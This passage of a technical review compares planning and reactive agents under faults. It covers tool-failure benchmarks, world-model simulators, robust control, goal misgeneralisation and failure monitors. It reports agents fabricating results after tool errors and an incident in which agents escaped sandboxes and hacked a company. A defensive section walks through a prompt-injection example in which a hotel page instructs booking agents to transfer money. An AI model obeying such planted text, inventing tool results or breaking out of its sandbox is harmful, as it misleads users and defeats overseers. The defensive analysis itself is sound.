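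The payment service can also make retries safe for all three designs by accepting a unique key with each request and ignoring any second request with the same key. The agent must then reuse the key when it retries, which is easy for a fixed program but less certain for a language model that writes each request from scratch.

### Tests that break the tools

Gupta's study injects faults into two agent designs, ReAct and Reflexion, the second of which adds a step where the model reflects on its failures. The study uses 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, and mostly an older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. At the fault level tested, about 15–20% of tool calls fail. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81%) and Reflexion from 35 of 52 (67%). Reflexion made 1.8 extra tool calls per fault, compared with 1.2 for ReAct.

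Gupta suggests that ReAct's simpler retries explain the difference. The evidence for any difference is weak, since two equally good agents would differ by this much about one time in eight. Still, the result counts against the idea that more deliberation after an error reliably helps. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) also finds that reflection alone doesn't make recovery reliable. In its tests, agents sometimes made up results even when the tool's error message was in their context.

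*AgentCheck* (2026) altered tool responses in twelve ways, with ten trials of each. It ran Gemini with two agent loops, one of them ReAct, and each passed 96 of 120 trials. Across language models, the totals ranged from 77 for Llama to 105 for DeepSeek. The choice of language model mattered much more here than the choice of loop, though neither Gemini loop was a planner. Agents passed 86% to 100% of trials on average when a tool failed to execute properly, but 42% to 52% when it returned bad data.

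*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap with a larger benchmark, ToolMaze, which has 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools. In each task, a fault occurs at a point chosen in advance. The fault is either explicit, such as an error code, or hidden, such as a correctly formatted reply with wrong contents. It is also either temporary, so that a retry works, or permanent, so that the agent has to find another route or stop. The table shows success rates in percent for two of the nine models, with standard instructions and with instructions that warn of tool failures and outline ways to recover.

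| | No fault | Explicit, temporary | Explicit, permanent | Hidden, temporary | Hidden, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0 | 49.0 | 27.0 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, warned | 76.3 | 75.5 | 39.5 | 27.8 | 25.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3 | 59.8 | 30.0 | 6.8 | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, warned | 68.8 | 65.3 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 34.0 |

The warning almost eliminated the effect of explicit, temporary faults on Claude. Changing an agent's instructions can therefore greatly affect how it handles faults, even if its design stays the same. Averaged over all nine models, however, agents recovered from only 28% of hidden temporary faults even with the warning, compared with 81% of explicit temporary ones.

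Larger models were better at ordinary tasks, but their advantage in recovery was smaller. Among six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 points in success on ordinary tasks but only 4.9 points in recovery. Zhu and colleagues conclude that recovery is a separate ability that may need its own training.

The timed-out payment combines both kinds of fault, because the error is explicit but its effect is hidden. Neither ToolMaze nor Gupta's benchmark appears to include this case. ToolMaze replaces the faulty call with a prepared reply, and Gupta's procedure, as printed, returns a timeout message without running the tool, so retrying is always safe in both. Gupta's example check for a successful booking also tests only whether the reservation is confirmed for the right passenger, so it would pass an agent that had paid twice. An agent that always retries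 could score well on these benchmarks but charge real customers twice.

### Agents with a simulator they can consult

WebDreamer, an early example of planning with a world model, uses a language model to simulate web pages. According to *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024), it did substantially better than reactive agents on three benchmarks. It was also competitive with tree search run on the actual websites, and four to five times as efficient. Searching on a live site is often impractical because the agent can't undo actions such as payments.

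*R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) later reported that language models predict the next state well but get much worse over a full procedure. This limitation should matter less for deciding whether to retry a payment, which needs only one or two steps of lookahead.

*From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) tested language models as simulators for Diplomacy, a board game in which all players move at once. When the agent didn't know the other players' moves, its plans looked more successful in the simulator than they were in the real game. Considering more candidate actions raised the predicted gain but not the actual gain, which is what model exploitation would produce.

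Qian's group gave nine vision-language models an optional simulator that exactly copied the environment, which ruled out errors in the world model. The four kinds of task included navigation, moving objects with a robot arm and the box-pushing game Sokoban. Each vision-language model also did the tasks without the simulator, so the comparison holds the model's strength constant.

When the simulator was available, average success fell by 4 to 8 percentage points for six of the nine models, stayed the same for one, and rose by 1 or 2 points for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. Llama 4 Maverick used the simulator in more than 99% of tasks and lost 8 points, while GPT-5 used it in 21% and gained 1. When the researchers required every model to simulate before acting, average performance dropped on all four kinds of task.

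An accurate world model is not enough to make a language-model agent plan effectively. Qian and colleagues found that agents often replanned in loops without making progress, or used the simulator to confirm a single guess instead of comparing several. A payment agent that checks only one guess might simulate the retry, see a confirmed booking and never consider the lookup. In Qian and colleagues' study, success was also lower in runs with more simulator calls, although harder tasks may prompt more calls.

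### World models written as programs

Two studies use ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games in which the player starts without knowing the rules or the goal. An agent's score depends on how many moves it needs compared with a human baseline. A score of 100 means roughly that the agent finished every level in no more moves than the baseline.

*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) tested four versions of a coding agent on the 25 public games. The first had to keep a written description of how each game works. The second also had to maintain a program that simulates the game. The third added prompts to simplify that program, and the fourth added tools that check whether it reproduces every past observation exactly. Each version ran with two language models at two levels of reasoning effort.

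| Model and effort | Text | Program | Simplified program | Simplified and checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

The checked version scored highest in every row but used the most computing resources. The strength of the language model mattered more than the form of the world model. The best and worst versions within a row differed by 5 to 14 points, while moving from the weakest language model setting to the strongest raised the text version's score by 38 points. With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the text version completed every level with 41% fewer moves than the human baseline. All four versions kept some description of the game's rules, so Rodionov's results don't show how an agent would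 do without one.

Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (2026), in *Tycho*, did include an agent without an executable world model. They ran Claude Opus 4.8 on the same 25 games under four arrangements with the same budget limits. In the first, the agent reasoned directly from its record of the game. In the second, it could write and edit a simulator itself. In the third, it could ask a second agent, the builder, to do so. In the fourth, the system automatically called the builder at new levels, after fatal moves, and whenever the simulator failed a check.

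| | No simulator | Written by the agent | Builder on request | Automatic repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 79.1 | 85.4 | 88.5 | 83.1 |
| Levels completed, of 183 | 157 | 162 | 166 | 162 |
| Predictions that matched the next screen | – | 13.9% | 16.2% | 88.1% |
| Calls to the builder | – | 0 | 147 | 1,192 |
| Recommended moves followed exactly | – | 25 of 29 | 35 of 68 | 552 of 970 |
| Estimated cost | $5,660 | $7,270 | $5,780 | $8,030 |

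The builder on request beat direct reasoning by 9.4 points, doing better on 11 games, tying on 11 and doing worse on 3. Automatic repair produced by far the most accurate simulators but scored lower than either of the other arrangements with a simulator. It had a working simulator before only 52% of moves, and five of its games ended because they reached the limit on language-model calls. Some of the less accurate simulators may still have been useful as scratch work.

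In one game, the agent expected a moving patrol to step out of its way, but contact destroyed the patrol. The builder added the missing rule, confirmed that the corrected program reproduced all 168 recorded changes, and found a 12-move route that the agent followed to the end. In another game, the simulator reproduced every observed move, but nobody had yet seen a level end, so the agent had to guess the goal. It tried one guess after another, each with a plan that worked in the simulator, but the guesses were wrong, and after 314 moves it had completed no level. The simulators also predicted none of the 22 fatal moves for which a working simulator was available.

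How closely an agent follows advice affects how well an observer can predict its moves. When Opus 4.8 could consult the builder on request, it followed only about half of the recommendations exactly. Two newer models scored 100 with the same arrangement. GPT-5.6 Sol followed 98% of recommendations and Opus 5 followed 84%, but GPT-5.6 Sol received recommendations for only about 8% of its moves. Lehmann and colleagues note that the agent might have chosen the same moves without the advice, since it had the same evidence as the builder.

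The researchers ran each arrangement only once and had used five of the games to develop the system. The games' rules also stay fixed, so a wrong prediction means the agent hasn't yet understood the game, not that something has broken. Gupta, and separately Zhu's group, broke tools without comparing planners with reactive agents, while Qian's and Lehmann's groups compared agents with and without a simulator but introduced no faults. None of these studies isolates the effect of planning on recovery from a broken tool while holding the language model constant.

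### Fixing the plan before reading outside text

The main security argument for plan-first agents concerns *prompt injection*, where an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read. A hotel's web page might contain an instruction for booking agents to transfer money to a certain account. A ReAct agent chooses its next action based on a transcript that includes this instruction, so the attacker may be able to get it to use any of its tools. If a plan-first agent fixes its plan before opening the page, and a program strictly follows that plan, the instruction can't add a transfer.

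This protection covers only which tools the agent uses and in what order. The page still supplies details such as the price. If the plan includes paying a deposit to the account shown on the page, the attacker can collect the deposit without adding a step. Designers need separate limits on these details, such as a maximum price and a list of approved payees.

One objection to a fixed plan is that it can't respond to a real fault. But a timeout message is text from outside the agent, just as an attack is. If the agent asks the language model for a new plan after every error, an attacker can fake an error to trigger replanning and then try to influence the new plan.

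One compromise is to write the responses to faults into the original plan. For example, if the payment times out, the program looks up charges for this booking. If it finds one, it confirms the seat. If it finds none, it pays once more with the same key. If the lookup also fails, it stops and alerts the traveller. An attacker can influence which of these branches the program takes but can't add a new one.

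However, this works only for faults that someone anticipated, and the number of branches grows quickly. A plan with five steps and four possible faults at each needs 20 branches to cover single faults and another 160 to cover every pair of faults at different steps.

A program can also detect faults nobody listed by comparing each result with a prediction. Rodionov gave the checked version of his agent a tool that predicts the next observation, takes one step, and abandons the rest of the plan if the prediction was wrong. The agent's instructions never mentioned the tool, so his scores don't measure its value. In the payment example, the tool would stop at the timeout because the plan predicted a receipt. That would prevent a second charge, but someone would still have to find out about the first one.

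## Whether an explicit model limits how bad a failure gets

An agent that predicts a double charge can avoid it by not retrying the payment. The main safety argument for planners is that they can avoid every kind of harm this way. A designer adds constraints to the search that rule out unacceptable outcomes, such as the arm hitting a person. The planner rejects any action sequence that the world model predicts would violate a constraint, however well it scores otherwise. A robot with a weak shoulder motor might then fail to clear the table, but it wouldn't hurt anyone in the attempt. A plain reactive policy has no comparable way to reject a harmful action.

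If this works, it limits the harm even when nobody can forecast the failure. It works only if the designer can define the harm, the model still predicts that harm correctly after the fault, and the search always has at least one acceptable plan left.

### LeCun's guardrails and Dalrymple's proofs

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has long argued for a version of this. LeCun (2022) divides an agent into modules: one estimates the state of the world, a world model predicts future states, a cost module computes the agent's "discomfort", and an actor searches for the best action sequence. LeCun (2023) calls this objective-driven AI, and LeCun (2024) wants such systems to be safe by design, not through fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, his proposed guardrails include empathy,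 obedience to humans and simple rules such as not running people over.

Whether a guardrail is a penalty or a constraint affects which risks a planner takes. Suppose breaking a mug loses 50 points, and a quick route across the table has a 1% chance of breaking one. The expected penalty is 0.5 points, so a planner that gains 1 point from the time saved will take the risk. A constraint that rejects any plan with a risk above 0.1% would rule the route out. A limit of zero would rule out almost every plan, because a realistic model gives every lift some chance of a slip. Even with the 0.1% limit, a robot that takes a 0.1% risk on each of 1,000 lifts has a 63% chance of breaking at least one mug.

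Choosing the costs is also difficult. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* argues that his design leads to controllable AI only if someone solves a hard open problem with the module that contains the built-in costs. LeCun's safety claim is so far about a design rather than measured behaviour. According to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026), he doesn't expect AMI's planned applications in industry and robotics to arrive next year.

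LeCun also sees recent incidents with language-model agents as engineering failures. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face. LeCun blames leaky sandboxes, the isolated environments that should have contained the agents, and calls such incidents "totally preventable" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). If he is right about the cause, the incident also shows a risk in his own proposal, because a guardrail fails when its designers are wrong about what it blocks.

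Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want a proof or a numerical bound. Their approach combines a world model, a *safety specification* that defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* that checks whether the AI system meets the specification. The resulting guarantee is relative to the world model. In their simplest example, the model is wrong with a probability of at most $\epsilon$ per step. A policy that is provably safe in the model for $n$ steps is then safe in reality with a probability of at least

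$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

For 1,000 steps and an $\epsilon$ of one in a million, this is 99.9%. If a fault raises $\epsilon$ to one in a thousand, the figure falls to 37%.

One objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, for example by representing a person as a set of possible behaviours, all of which the verifier has to check. They add that every safety strategy rests on assumptions that could be wrong, and that a world model makes those assumptions explicit. This helps with faults, because an engineer who knows that a proof assumes a healthy motor can monitor the motor. However, they rank a trained black-box simulator only one level above having no world model, and the video models inside world action models would probably belong at that level.

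LeCun's argument favours planners, but Dalrymple's also applies to agents that don't plan. The guaranteed-safe approach doesn't depend on how developers made the AI system, so a verifier could check a reactive policy against a world model that the policy never uses.

### A cart near the edge of a table

Control engineers have used constraints in planning for decades. In robust model predictive control (MPC), the controller chooses plans that satisfy every constraint under any disturbance in a set the designer fixes in advance, as Allan, Bates and colleagues (2016) explain in *On the inherent robustness of optimal and suboptimal MPC*.

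Suppose a cart on a table falls off if its position exceeds 5. Each command $u_t$ moves it to

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + d_t,$$

where $d_t$ is a random push of at most 0.2 in either direction. The cart starts at 0 and its task is to get as close to the edge as it safely can. A robust planner aims no higher than 4.8, so the cart never goes beyond $4.8 + 0.2 = 5$. This covers every possible series of pushes, which no number of test runs could do.

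The planner also has to take its own later corrections into account. Because it will observe each push and correct for it, a margin of 0.2 is enough at every step. If it had to commit to 15 commands in advance, the pushes could add up to 3, and it would have to aim for 2 at the end of the plan.

If a fault raises the pushes to 0.5, the cart can reach 5.3. The guarantee holds only for errors within the range the designer assumed, and a push is only one source of error. The table shows how far the cart can go with the same planner under several faults.

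| Fault | Highest possible position | Do prediction errors exceed 0.2? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | no |
| Pushes of up to 0.5 | 5.3 | yes |
| Motor at half its strength | 5.2 | yes |
| Motor at 1.5 times its strength | 7.4 | yes |
| Position sensor reads 0.3 too low | 5.3 | no |

Stronger pushes cause a violation no larger than the extra push. A motor that is too strong is much worse, because the first command of 4.8 takes the cart to 7.2 even without a push, and an alarm based on prediction errors would come too late. With the weak motor, the first large error appears when the cart is still far from the edge, so the planner has time to correct its model. The faulty sensor never triggers the alarm, because its readings change just as the model predicts.

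The designer can allow for larger faults, but the cart then has to move more cautiously even when it has no fault. Aiming for 4.5 allows for pushes of 0.5. If the motor could be up to 1.5 times its normal strength and the pushes stay at their original size, the first command can't exceed 3.2. Allan and colleagues note that designers often use conservative estimates of the disturbances, and that planning for the worst case takes a lot of computation and often performs poorly.

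Planning can also reduce the safety margin in practice. The best plan here runs up to the limit, so the planner keeps the cart where a slightly larger push would send it over the edge. If human demonstrators had parked the cart at 4, a policy that copied them would reach only 4.5 under the stronger pushes, even though it has no guarantee.

A fault can also leave the planner without an acceptable plan. Suppose the table extends past 5, but 5 is a line the cart must not cross, and a push takes the cart to 5.3. If the motor can move it by at most 0.4 per step, no command brings it back to 4.8 in one step, so a search that accepts only safe plans finds none. Allan and colleagues therefore replace hard constraints on the state with penalties large enough to enforce the constraints whenever that is possible. The planner then always has a plan to choose, but it no longer rules out every violation.

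### Small errors that defeat an optimal controller

The cart tolerates small errors fairly well, but some optimal controllers tolerate almost none. If a controller is optimal for a linear system with quadratic costs and observes the full state, it remains stable even when its motors lose up to half their strength. In 1978, the engineer John Doyle showed with a counterexample that no such guarantee holds when the controller has to estimate the state from noisy measurements, using a filter that combines them with a model's predictions.

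His example has two state variables. Let $m$ be the true strength of the motor relative to the model, so that $m = 1$ means the model is correct. The system can be stable only if

$$m < 1 + \frac{1}{df}, \qquad d = 2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}, \quad f = 2+\sqrt{4+q},$$

where $\sigma$ is the strength of the random disturbances and $q$ is the cost of deviations from the target compared with the cost of effort. With $\sigma$ and $q$ both at 1, the limit is about 1.056, so a motor that is 6% stronger than the model assumes makes the system unstable, meaning that small deviations keep growing. With both at 1,000, an error of 0.1% is enough. Engineers often raised these two values in the hope of making a controller more robust, which in this example has the opposite effect.

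A planner with the same model, costs and filter as the controller in Doyle's example would choose the same commands, given a long enough horizon and no constraints limiting its choices, even though Doyle's controller doesn't search while it acts. Being optimal for a model therefore doesn't protect an agent against small errors in that model. Doyle concluded that engineers have to test the margins of each design, and suggested designing the filter as if there were extra noise to make it less sensitive.

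Adding constraints can also make MPC less robust to disturbances. *Examples when nonlinear model predictive control is nonrobust* (Grimm, Tuna and colleagues, 2004) gives cases where MPC is stable if its model is exactly right but loses that stability under arbitrarily small disturbances. *Examples of zero robustness in constrained model predictive control* (2003), by the same four researchers, traces this to constraints on the state or on where a short plan must end. The disturbances can keep the system far from its target indefinitely, even though the planner can still find a plan that meets the constraints at every step.

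This can't happen with a linear system whose constraints are *convex*, meaning a straight line between any two allowed states passes only through allowed states. A jug on the table makes the constraints non-convex, because a straight line from one side of the jug to the other goes through it. Tiny pushes can then keep returning the robot's hand to the point where the planner switches between the left route and the right one.

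A reactive policy without memory has the same weakness as a planner. Tuna, Sanfelice and colleagues observe in *Hybrid MPC* that when a controller avoids an obstacle based on the measured state, its tolerance for measurement noise shrinks to zero as it takes measurements more often. If the hand moves 10 mm sideways between measurements, an error of about 10 mm can make it appear on the other side of the dividing line. If the controller measures ten times as often, an error of about 1 mm is enough.

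The failures in Grimm and colleagues' examples are less harmful than the one in Doyle's. The hand never arrives, but it doesn't have to hit the jug, while the deviations in Doyle's example grow until something stops them. Engineers can also repair many of these designs. *Reformulating Nonrobust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* reworks three of the published examples with softer constraints and penalties. Allan and colleagues prove that a planner with softened constraints tolerates all disturbances up to some positive size, even if its search stops early, as long as the resulting plan is at least as good as the acceptable plan it started from. The theorem doesn't give that size, so an engineer still has to check whether the tolerance covers a worn motor.

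### Proofs and filters for reactive policies

Engineers can also prove limits on what a reactive policy does. Suppose an arm must move at no more than 0.25 metres per second when a person is within 1 metre. Its policy is a tiny network that calculates the speed from the measured distance $x$:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\,2x-1), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\,1-x), \qquad \text{speed} = 0.2\,h_1 + 0.1\,h_2.$$

For distances between 0 and 1 metre, $h_1$ and $h_2$ both lie between 0 and 1, so the speed can't exceed 0.3. That bound is too high, but the engineer can get a lower one by splitting the range in half. Below 0.5 metres, $h_1$ is 0 and the speed is at most 0.1. Above 0.5 metres, $h_2$ is at most 0.5 and the speed is at most 0.25. Together, these calculations show that the speed is at most 0.25 at every distance up to 1 metre. Doing the same for a large vision-language-action policy would be much harder,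 partly because it is hard to define the set of all camera images that show a person nearby.

Dalrymple and colleagues note that without a world model, one can verify only how a policy's outputs depend on its inputs, not what those outputs lead to. An arm verified to move slowly can still push a glass off the table. A limit that holds for every possible input still holds when a sensor fails, since a broken sensor only gives the policy a different input. The limit on the arm's speed lacks this protection because it depends on the measured distance to a person, and a broken sensor might read 3 metres when the person is half a metre away.

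A *safety filter* is a program between the policy and the motors that checks the predicted outcome of each command and blocks or changes unsafe ones. For the cart, the filter calculates $x_t + u_t$ and reduces the command if the result is above 4.8. Any reactive policy with this filter has the same guarantee as the robust planner. The faults in the table can break that guarantee in the same way, because the filter relies on the same model.

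If the cart has momentum, the filter also has to predict whether the cart can still stop. At 2 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 1 metre per second every second, the cart needs 2 metres to stop. If the brakes wear down to half their strength and the filter still starts braking 2 metres from the edge, the cart will go over at 1.4 metres per second. Some filters need no model, such as a cap on speed or a list of approved payees, but they can't take the situation into account.

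The guarantee therefore comes from checking actions against a model, which a design can do with or without planning. When the check rejects an action, a planner can search for another way to reach the goal, while a filter that only reduces commands may leave the robot stuck at the limit. Some filter designs switch to a backup controller instead. However, a planner's search can also find plans that the model wrongly predicts to be safe, a problem known as model exploitation.

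### Capable agents with the wrong goal

Suppose a robot learned what to value in kitchens where everything on the table was a dirty dish. It may have learned to value an empty table. If someone then leaves a laptop on the table, a planner with a good world model will find a reliable way to put the laptop in the sink.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes this *goal misgeneralisation*, where an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in new conditions, from *capability misgeneralisation*, where it acts incompetently. A more accurate world model should reduce incompetence. But if the planner's learned reward is biased, a more accurate model can make the failure worse, because the planner pursues the wrong goal more effectively. A reactive policy can also competently pursue the wrong goal, so the danger is not limited to planners.

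The first experiments to demonstrate goal misgeneralisation don't support that conclusion, because they used reactive agents. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained networks without memory to play simple video games by trial and error. In each test, they changed something that had always accompanied the reward in training.

| Game | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
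|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | coin always at the right-hand end | coin anywhere | ran to the right-hand end and usually ignored the coin |
| Maze with cheese | cheese always in the top right corner | cheese anywhere | went to the top right corner |
| Maze with a line | reward for reaching a yellow line | a red line and a yellow gem | chose the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and chests | twice as many chests as keys, reward for opening chests | twice as many keys as chests | collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

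The agents still avoided obstacles and found their way through the mazes. The CoinRun agent got much better at pursuing the coin when the researchers placed it randomly in just 2% of the training levels. That is an easy fix if the designer knows which coincidence to break, but they may not think of putting a laptop on the table.

Langosco and colleagues also tested a way to distinguish the two kinds of failure. In a small grid world, they compared how well pursuit of some goal and an arbitrary fixed policy each explained an agent's path. They calculated a 99.99% probability that a path to the wrong square was goal-directed, and a 7% probability for a path by an agent that had only memorised its moves. The CoinRun agent is easy to predict even though it fails, like the arm that reaches for a mug's old position.

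The CoinRun agent was trained alongside a *critic*, a network that estimates how much reward will follow from each state. The critic gave its highest values to states near the end wall, and the presence of the coin made no clear difference. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases, so the agent and the critic had learned two different wrong goals. Planners such as MuZero rely on a learned value estimate of this kind. A planner that scored its rollouts with this critic would probably have stopped at the wall and also ignored the coin.

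The risk therefore depends on where the goal comes from as well as whether the agent plans. A planner whose designer had written "reach the coin" into the scoring rule would have gone for the coin, if it could recognise one. But a hand-written goal can also be wrong. For example, a robot scored only on putting every dish in the sink may chip a mug on the way.

Langosco and colleagues tested no planners, so they don't show which design misgeneralises more often or does more damage. They suggest that a capable agent with the wrong goal may be more dangerous than an incompetent one, because it can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states. Planning could well add to this danger, since the planner that found routes through unfamiliar mazes better than learned policies did would presumably be just as good at finding routes to the wrong destination.

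Constraints offer some protection here because they apply whatever the goal is. A planner whose goal is an empty table, but which must keep electronics away from water, would put the laptop somewhere other than the sink. It has to recognise the laptop, though, and a learned recogniser can misgeneralise just as a learned goal can. If the recogniser mistakes a closed laptop for a tray, the plan will satisfy the constraint in the planner's model and still put the laptop in the sink.

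## The cost of planning and designs that combine both

A planner that can find a safe place for the laptop also has to find it in time. Its work for each decision is roughly

$$\text{work} = N \times H \times \tau,$$

where $N$ is the number of candidate plans, $H$ is the planning horizon and $\tau$ is the time the world model needs for one prediction. The planner that lifts the plate compares 200 candidates of 15 commands each, which takes 3,000 predictions. Crosby, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Back on Track*, give a realistic value for $\tau$. Their compact world model takes 9.5 ms to produce one rollout of 16 steps, or about 0.6 ms per prediction. At that speed, 3,000 predictions in a row would take about 1.8 seconds.

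Graphics processors reduce planning time by computing many rollouts in parallel. Crosby and colleagues ran 256 rollouts in 44 ms, which would have taken 2.4 seconds one at a time. Parallel computing helps less with a long horizon, because each prediction in a rollout needs the one before it. A longer horizon also increases the number of possible sequences. Eight options at each of three steps give 512. *STORM* uses these settings but runs only eight simulations per decision, just enough to try each first option once, because its video model is too slow for a larger search.

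### Six centimetres or five metres

In Zhang and colleagues' comparison of world action models (WAMs) and VLAs, π0.5 took 63 ms to produce a batch of commands, Cosmos Policy took 390 ms, and LingBot-VA took 5,230 ms at its slowest setting. A mug rolling across a table at 1 metre per second would move 6 cm, 39 cm and 5.2 metres, respectively, before the first command was ready. None of these times includes a search among alternatives.

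A delay can act as a fault even when every part of the robot works. Take the cart with a healthy motor, which reaches 0 in one step by commanding the negative of its position. If each command arrives one step late, the cart moves according to

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - x_{t-1}.$$

Starting at rest at 8, it goes to 0, −8, −8, 0, 8, 8 and repeats this cycle without settling. An agent that knows the length of the delay can correct for it, but this is harder if the delay varies, as it does when a planner searches longer in difficult situations.

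### Several actions per computation

Robots reduce the waiting by carrying out several actions from each computation, but they then respond later to anything unexpected.

Suppose a robot executes 25 commands per second and stands still while it computes. If something goes wrong just after it takes an image, it first finishes computing from the old image, then executes $k$ commands, then computes again from a new image. With a computing time of $T$ seconds, its slowest response takes

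$$2T + \frac{k}{25}$$

seconds. The table applies this to the three models above, executing either one command or the whole batch.

| Model and commands executed | Share of time spent waiting | Slowest response | Distance at 1 metre per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, 1 command | 61% | 0.17 s | 17 cm |
| π0.5, 50 commands | 3% | 2.1 s | 2.1 m |
| Cosmos Policy, 1 command | 91% | 0.82 s | 82 cm |
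| Cosmos Policy, 16 commands | 38% | 1.4 s | 1.4 m |
| LingBot-VA (slowest setting), 1 command | 99% | 10.5 s | 10.5 m |
| LingBot-VA (slowest setting), 32 commands | 80% | 11.7 s | 11.7 m |

A fast reactive policy that executes its whole batch of commands can therefore respond later than a slower model with a shorter batch. π0.5 can avoid this by discarding most of its batch and computing a new one. LingBot-VA would gain little from this because it spends nearly all of its response time computing.

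Responding sooner doesn't always raise the success rate. In simulation, Crosby and colleagues' planner normally executed five actions from each plan. When they cut this to two, the success rate fell from 82.3% to 81.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. However, they didn't introduce sudden faults, which would make a late response harmful.

### Planning only when needed

An agent can avoid much of the delay from planning by using a reactive policy most of the time and planning only in difficult situations. On Crosby and colleagues' real robot, the policy takes 180 ms to produce four commands. The planner runs only when a correction is needed, and takes another 108 ms, or 27 ms per command. The extra delay therefore comes when something is already going wrong.

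Labiosa and Hanna (2026), in *When to Plan*, trained an agent to make this choice. At each decision, a small network called the chooser either uses the reactive policy's next action or starts a short, medium or long plan. Each action takes one unit of time, and computing each step of a plan takes another half unit. The chooser learns by trial and error to reach the goal in as little time as possible.

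The reactive policy consists of four networks that imitate the planner on half of the tasks. The chooser takes as input the networks' uncertainty about the next action, the distance to the goal and its own previous choice, along with the same information from recent decisions. The table gives the average time taken, including planning. "Best fixed plan" is whichever of the three plan lengths worked best on each task.

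| Task | Always react | Best fixed plan | Chooser | Share of choices that were plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing boxes | 133.0 | 44.7 | 24.3 | 56% |
| Finding a key and opening a door | 135.2 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 76% |
| Moving a robot arm past obstacles | 132.4 | 30.0 | 12.2 | 23% |
| Maze | 56.2 | 24.5 | 19.3 | 49% |
| Navigation | 140.8 | 41.2 | 39.6 | 80% |

The chooser was faster than every fixed strategy on all five tasks. Its advantage was largest with the robot arm and the boxes, and small in navigation and the door task. The planner had a perfect model and nothing else moved while it planned, so the results show the benefit of saving time but not the harm that model error can cause.

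When Labiosa and Hanna added a little random noise to an agent's actions, the agent planned less. The share of reactive choices rose from about 45% to 70%, and the share of long plans fell from about 20% to 5%. The agent carries out each plan to the end without checking it against new observations, so errors build up. The result might have been different if the agent had replanned after every action.

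The chooser also needed both its uncertainty score and its record of recent decisions. Removing the record raised the average cost over the five tasks from 24.1 to 43.5, and removing the score raised it to 36.8. The record probably matters because it shows whether the agent is getting closer to its goal. It might also help after damage, when the four networks could agree and still be wrong, as an ensemble of world models can. Labiosa and Hanna leave open whether the chooser could track a reactive policy that gets worse over time.

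### Alarms from prediction errors

A world model offers another trigger, the gap between the predicted and observed results of an action. If $\hat o_t$ is the prediction, $o_t$ the observation and $d$ a measure of the difference, the alarm goes off when

$$d(\hat o_t, o_t) > \eta$$

for some threshold $\eta$. This is much cheaper than planning because the model has to predict only the chosen action.

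Even a low rate of false alarms adds up over a long task. If the alarm goes off by mistake on 1% of steps, and these mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a run of 200 steps is

$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87.$$

To keep false alarms to 5% of runs, the designer would need a rate of about one false alarm in 3,900 steps. Real prediction errors tend to cluster, so the false alarms would occur in fewer runs.

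Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, sets the threshold for whole runs instead. His monitor doesn't need a world model. It compares the overlapping actions in a policy's successive batches and adds up the disagreements over the run. The threshold is a total that only a small share of successful runs exceed. This controls false alarms but can delay real ones. Suppose the disagreement is normally 1 per step, the threshold for a 200-step run is 210, and a fault raises the disagreement to 3 per step. If the fault begins after step 180, the alarm goes off 11 steps later. If it begins after step 20, the alarm takes 64 steps.

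A policy can also fail while its actions remain consistent, for instance by putting a dish in the wrong place. Agia therefore adds a vision-language model that uses video of the robot to assess whether it is making progress. Together, the two monitors detected over 97% of failures in his tests.

Qin, Tan and Wang (2026), in *Future Anchored Verification and Online Recovery for World Action Models*, built an alarm that uses prediction errors. Their system, FAVOR, works with a world action model (WAM) that generates images of the future and then infers 16 actions from them. After every fourth action, a small network compares the camera image with the image the WAM predicted for that moment. The researchers trained the network partly on runs in which they added noise to the robot arm's commands or scaled them, which resembles a motor fault.

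Qin and colleagues set the alarm to go off in about 5% of successful runs. On the standard LIBERO tasks, it then detected 97.1% of failed runs, while two direct measures of image difference detected 67.6% and 73.5%.

Even this alarm would usually be false on LIBERO, where the WAM fails in only 2.15% of runs. In 10,000 runs, it would catch about 209 of 215 failures but also go off in about 489 successful runs, so 70% of alarms would be false. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but could miss more failures. On the altered scenes of LIBERO-Plus, where the WAM fails in 27% of runs, only about 12% of alarms would be false if the error rates stayed the same.

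### When the sensor is at fault

A faulty sensor can cause missed or false alarms, because the alarm compares predictions with sensor readings. The cart whose position sensor read 0.3 too low never produced a large prediction error, so the alarm stayed off. Sudden glare can set off the alarm even when the robot's arm is where it should be. The planner then takes over and has to plan from the same bad image.

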